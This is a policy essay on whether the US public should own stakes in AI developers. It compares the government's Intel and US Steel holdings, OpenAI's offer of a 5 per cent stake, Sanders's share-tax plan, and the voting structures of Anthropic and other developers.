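The Pentagon was only a customer of Anthropic, so Anthropic could turn it down. An owner with enough votes can replace the people who run a company. Some politicians and executives now want the American public to own part of the AI developers. Since 2025 the US government has taken or announced stakes in about 40 companies, mostly in fields such as chips, minerals and energy, and apparently not in any leading AI developer. Its largest stake has produced a large paper profit but very little control.

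### What the government owns

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of the chip maker Intel for about $8.9 billion, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*. The money came from the CHIPS Act and a Pentagon chip programme. According to Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, the government had already promised Intel much of it as grants, so the administration did not have to ask Congress for more.

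The deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder but gave it no board seat and no special right to information. The government also promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). About a third of the shares stay in escrow until Intel meets milestones in the Pentagon programme. The administration also dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms on an earlier $2.2 billion grant, so in some ways the government had more power over Intel before it became a shareholder.

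One term could still influence whether Intel keeps its chip factories. The government has a five-year warrant to buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share, but can use it only if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its foundry business (the factories that make chips for other companies). Intel's shares closed at $93.74 on 27 October 2026. At that price, selling the foundry would let the government buy each share for about $74 less than it was worth, at the other shareholders' expense. This gives Intel a good reason to keep the foundry, even though the government has no vote on the matter.

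Ehsan values the government's shares that day at about $40.6 billion. The gain of almost $32 billion equals about $93 per US resident. But residents have not received this money, and Roytburg notes that the gain appears in no budget document, because federal rules treat buying shares as spending and have little way of recording what the shares earn.

The number of stakes is growing quickly. No official list exists, but DeHaven's count for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, rose from 34 to 40 in three weeks in October 2026 (*Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, 2026). Some of these deals are still only letters of intent. The Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, counts 43 because it includes investments by an agency that Congress set up to finance development abroad. The newest stakes bring even less formal influence than Intel's. On 22 October the Commerce Department offered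 four companies $389 million for research, in return for what it called a "minority, non-controlling, non-voting equity stake" in each.

American governments used to avoid owning companies and presented the exceptions as temporary crisis measures, according to Columbia Law School's *Beyond Unprecedented* (2026). When Congress created a $700 billion rescue fund in 2008, it appointed a special inspector general and an oversight panel, but the government's current stakes in companies have neither. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would set up a Treasury account for defence investments, require reviews of conflicts of interest and limit the size of each stake, according to Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake*. The bill would improve record-keeping but also make such stakes a normal part of government.

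### Proposals for a public stake in AI developers

OpenAI had been discussing a public wealth fund with the White House since at least mid-2025, before it proposed one in its April 2026 policy paper. The company suggested that developers donate 1 to 5 per cent of their shares, so that taxpayers would not have to buy them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.

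On 1 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much bolder plan, which DeHaven (2026) criticises in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Large AI companies would pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in the form of shares. The government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, and would use them to block decisions it thought harmful and promote ones it thought beneficial. Sanders wants the public to have control as well as the income that OpenAI offers.

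A few days later Trump confirmed that his administration was discussing public stakes in AI companies and said they "could be a beautiful thing". One possibility was to pay the returns to all American households as a dividend, according to Axios' *Pro Rata*. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government a 5 per cent stake. The talks were at an early stage, and Congress might have to approve any deal, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. Altman wanted other developers to do the same. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

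Altman says the aim is to give Americans more of the gains from AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby mentions other possible motives, such as winning Trump's favour or government contracts. He also notes that OpenAI is losing money. A government with billions of dollars in OpenAI shares would have an extra reason to rescue the company if it ran out of cash, so OpenAI might recover the value of the shares it gave away.

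No deal with OpenAI seems to have followed. Meanwhile, Anthropic has done something similar without the government. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund before filing to sell shares to the public in October. The fund's shares carry no votes except where the law requires them.

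### What 5 per cent would bring

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. A 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of some 342 million US residents. A public fund could pay that out only once, by selling the whole stake. If it instead spent about 3 per cent a year, as Norway's government aims to do with its oil fund, each resident would get less than $4 a year.

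The shares may well become more valuable. OpenAI reportedly hopes selling shares to the public will raise its valuation to $1 trillion, which would make the stake worth $50 billion, or $146 per person. Anthropic's valuation has risen faster, from $965 billion in July to an expected $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A 5 per cent stake would then be worth $75 billion, or about $219 per person. Even if OpenAI became worth ten times its March valuation, the 3 per cent payment would be about $37 per person a year. A fund this small could not replace the wages that Drago and Laine expect people to lose, though stakes in many companies would bring in more.

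Anthropic's filing describes five types of share, and the number of votes depends on the type. The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each, while business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which have almost none. A single Class F share has 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, and it belongs to a company owned by seven of the founders. All the Class A shares together can therefore never have more than 49.9 per cent.

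If the government got 5 per cent of Anthropic in Class N shares, it would have practically no votes. If it got Class A shares, it would have about 2.5 per cent of the vote (5 per cent of 49.9 per cent), or slightly more if the non-voting shares are left out of the calculation. With either class, it could not change the result of a vote on which the founders agreed. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote".

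Even Sanders's plan might not give the government a majority. Half of Anthropic's equity in Class A shares would carry somewhat more than a quarter of the general vote, unless the law also cancelled the founders' special share. Equal board representation would matter more, but with half the seats the government could only block decisions. It would still need the vote of at least one other director to pass the policies it favoured.

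### Who holds the deciding votes

At most of the leading developers, a few people or a single organisation can outvote everyone else.

| Developer | Who holds the deciding votes | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors | The board, or the foundation by first replacing the board |
| Anthropic | A trust for most board seats, and the founders for the other seats and general votes | The board |
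| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60 per cent of the votes | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, with a majority of the votes | The board, which Musk can replace |

Zuckerberg and Musk are also the chief executives of their companies, so in practice nobody can remove either of them without his consent. A 5 per cent public stake would not change that. OpenAI and Anthropic have more complicated arrangements that try to separate control from ownership.

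OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft had about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors had the rest. The foundation controls the company through a separate right to appoint its directors and replace them at any time, regardless of how many shares it holds. The board can dismiss Altman, and if it refused to, the foundation could appoint directors who would.

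This check is weaker than it sounds, because the two boards began with nearly the same members, including Altman. Formal power may also not be enough. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote on the board, but OpenAI could not have carried on without them.

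Public officials already have some power over OpenAI without owning any of it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's foundation as a charity, and they did not oppose the 2025 restructuring once OpenAI accepted certain conditions. One condition is that the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. A public stake of 5 per cent in ordinary shares would give officials no comparable power.

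Anthropic's founders share control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group meant to keep the company to its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them can control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of the founders for 90 days.

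The trust has a different special share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove most of the directors. It has four members and one empty seat. Its chair is Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. The trustees choose their own successors, so neither shareholders nor voters can replace them. They have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They cannot order Anthropic to change Claude or to dismiss Dario Amodei, but they can elect directors who might.

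The trust fills four of the seven board seats, a one-seat majority. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a board committee can reject the trust's choice for one of those four seats, or its attempt to remove that director without cause, and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, is to sit on the company's nominating committee. In a serious dispute between the trust and the founders, the employees might therefore decide whether the trust keeps its majority.

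One of the board seats filled by the trust was empty in October 2026, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie under the rules then in force. Unless he had to abstain, removing him would have required the votes of all three of the trust's directors and one other director. The trust could improve its chances of removing him by filling the empty seat.

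Both structures protect the developers from investors who want quick profits, which could make it easier to delay a dangerous model. They also exclude the public from control. Nobody outside Anthropic elected its trustees, though someone who distrusts Zuckerberg's majority at Meta might reasonably prefer them.

### The case for public stakes and the case against

Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker, of the progressive Roosevelt Institute, see public ownership as a question of democracy. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026), they ask whether people will have any meaningful say while a handful of companies remake work and public debate. They note that governments in Europe and Asia often own parts of large companies, including Volkswagen and Renault, and argue that these stakes help keep jobs at home. They also criticize Trump's deals for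 involving almost no public debate.

DeHaven's main objection is that the government already regulates AI companies, buys from them and investigates them. An owner that also does these things is like a referee with a financial interest in one of the teams. If a new safety rule would cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, or $85.2 billion, a government with 5 per cent of the shares would lose $4.26 billion by adopting it.

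Supporters can answer that the government already has such an interest. It takes 21 per cent of American companies' taxable profits, so anything that hurts OpenAI's future profits will also reduce tax revenue. But the tax applies to OpenAI and Anthropic equally. Suppose a defence contract would add $10 billion to the value of whichever company won it. A government that owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would gain $500 million in share value by choosing OpenAI, and nothing by choosing Anthropic.

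Owning the same percentage of every large developer would remove this reason to favour one of them. It would also make a deal that included OpenAI's rivals, as Altman has proposed, more attractive to the public than one with OpenAI alone. The government would still have a reason to favour the industry over people it might harm. If the dividend became large, voters might oppose rules that would reduce it.

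The Cato Institute's *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* also argues that the administration has obtained its stakes by intimidation, noting that officials threatened to block the foreign takeover of US Steel and stirred up opposition to Intel's management before getting shares in those companies. Wilkins and Tucker could reply that this is an argument for open debate and clear rules, not against public ownership. But DeHaven argues that the next president will inherit whatever powers this one establishes. Republicans who accept Trump's stake in Intel will find it hard to object in principle when a Democrat wants half of Anthropic.

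The rise in Intel's shares does not settle the dispute. Wilkins and Tucker point out that the stake is worth several times what the government paid, but the Cato Institute's *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* denies that the share price vindicates the purchase. Investors may have bought the shares partly because they expected the government to help a company it owned. If so, some of the profit reflects the favouritism that Cato fears. Roytburg adds that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. The White House says a trust managed by his children holds his assets, and nobody has alleged insider trading, but the overlap makes the government's decisions about the company harder to trust.

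Klaassen complains that the new stakes, unlike earlier bailouts, are "bids for control, without an exit strategy". In 2009 the government took about 61 per cent of General Motors to save it from collapse. It sold its last shares four years later, at a loss of more than $10 billion. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* would require a plan to sell before the government buys, along with legal authority, a clear purpose, and a check that no other tool would work better.

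A plan to sell makes sense for Intel, where the stated aim was to strengthen American chip-making. It makes less sense for a public wealth fund, because people would lose their share of AI's future growth when the fund sold. A permanent fund therefore needs permanent protection against conflicts of interest, which is harder to provide than a deadline for selling.

Critics also disagree about whether the government has gained control. Klaassen sees attempts to gain it, while LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* describes the Intel stake as "capital without control, ownership without governance". The formal terms of the stake support the second description. But officials who can withhold contracts and export licences may not need shareholder votes to control a company. General Motors' need for loans gave the government more control than its shares later did. In March 2009, two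 months before the company filed for bankruptcy, the Obama administration made its chief executive resign, although the government did not yet own any shares. After the government took a majority stake, the administration promised to stay out of daily management.

### Terms that would turn income into control

A golden share gives its holder special rights, such as a veto over certain decisions, however small the holding. The US government got one in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. According to the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026), the share has no conventional financial value, but it lets the government block some plant closures and other decisions. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but it dropped the plan after the commerce secretary threatened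 to use the golden share.

The government owns almost a tenth of Intel but has no comparable right there. The US Steel share lets the government stop the company from closing a plant, but not choose what the plant makes or force the owner to run it well. It also gives control to the president rather than to the public more broadly. While Trump is in office, the company needs consent from him or someone he chooses for the decisions the share covers, and Congress and the steelworkers have no vote.

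Norway's oil fund, by contrast, brings in a great deal of income for the public but gives the state little control over any one company. Parliament approves the main rules, the central bank manages the fund, and the fund may not hold more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in a listed company. Before shareholder meetings, it publishes how it will vote. In November 2025 it voted against a pay package for Elon Musk at Tesla that could be worth $1 trillion, but shareholders approved the package with more than three quarters of the votes cast.

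DeHaven calls Norway a poor precedent for Sanders's plan because Norway's fund grew from oil that the state already controlled, not from shares taken from private companies. That is a fair objection to a 50 per cent tax, but not to a gift such as OpenAI's. Sanders's bill also has practical problems. Axios reports that the bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI models, and asks whether the government's shares would come at the expense of pension funds. If a company doubled its shares to give the government half, a teachers' pension fund that owned 1 per cent would be left with 0.5 per cent.

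Norway has also found it hard to separate ownership from policy. Under its ethical rules, the fund sells its shares in companies involved in serious abuses. In November 2025 parliament suspended such sales while the government reviewed the rules, partly because ministers feared that the fund might have to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies, which had become an important source of income. An American fund with most of its money in AI would probably face much more pressure to change policy to protect its income.

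A middle course is for a government to hold a veto over major decisions, as the German state of Lower Saxony does at Volkswagen. It receives dividends and has 20 per cent of the votes, and major shareholder decisions need more than 80 per cent. A 5 per cent stake in an AI developer could carry a similar veto if the company's charter required the public shareholder's consent for a few named decisions, such as selling the company, weakening its safety committee or releasing a model that had failed an agreed test. To decide well on such a release, the shareholder would need full access to test results and staff who could understand them, neither of which the government got at Intel.

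Anthropic's trust holds a single share with no financial value that can elect most of the company's board. A public body with a similar share would have far more control than one with 5 per cent of the ordinary stock, but much would depend on who chose its members. If Trump had been able to choose them in February 2026, he could have had Anthropic's board replaced with directors willing to drop the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company would have had no reason to sue. A narrow veto would be safer than the power to elect the board, especially if Congress had to confirm the people who used it and they had to publish their reasons. Even then, they would need protection from dismissal, and Trump has already dismissed members of several agencies that Congress meant to be independent.
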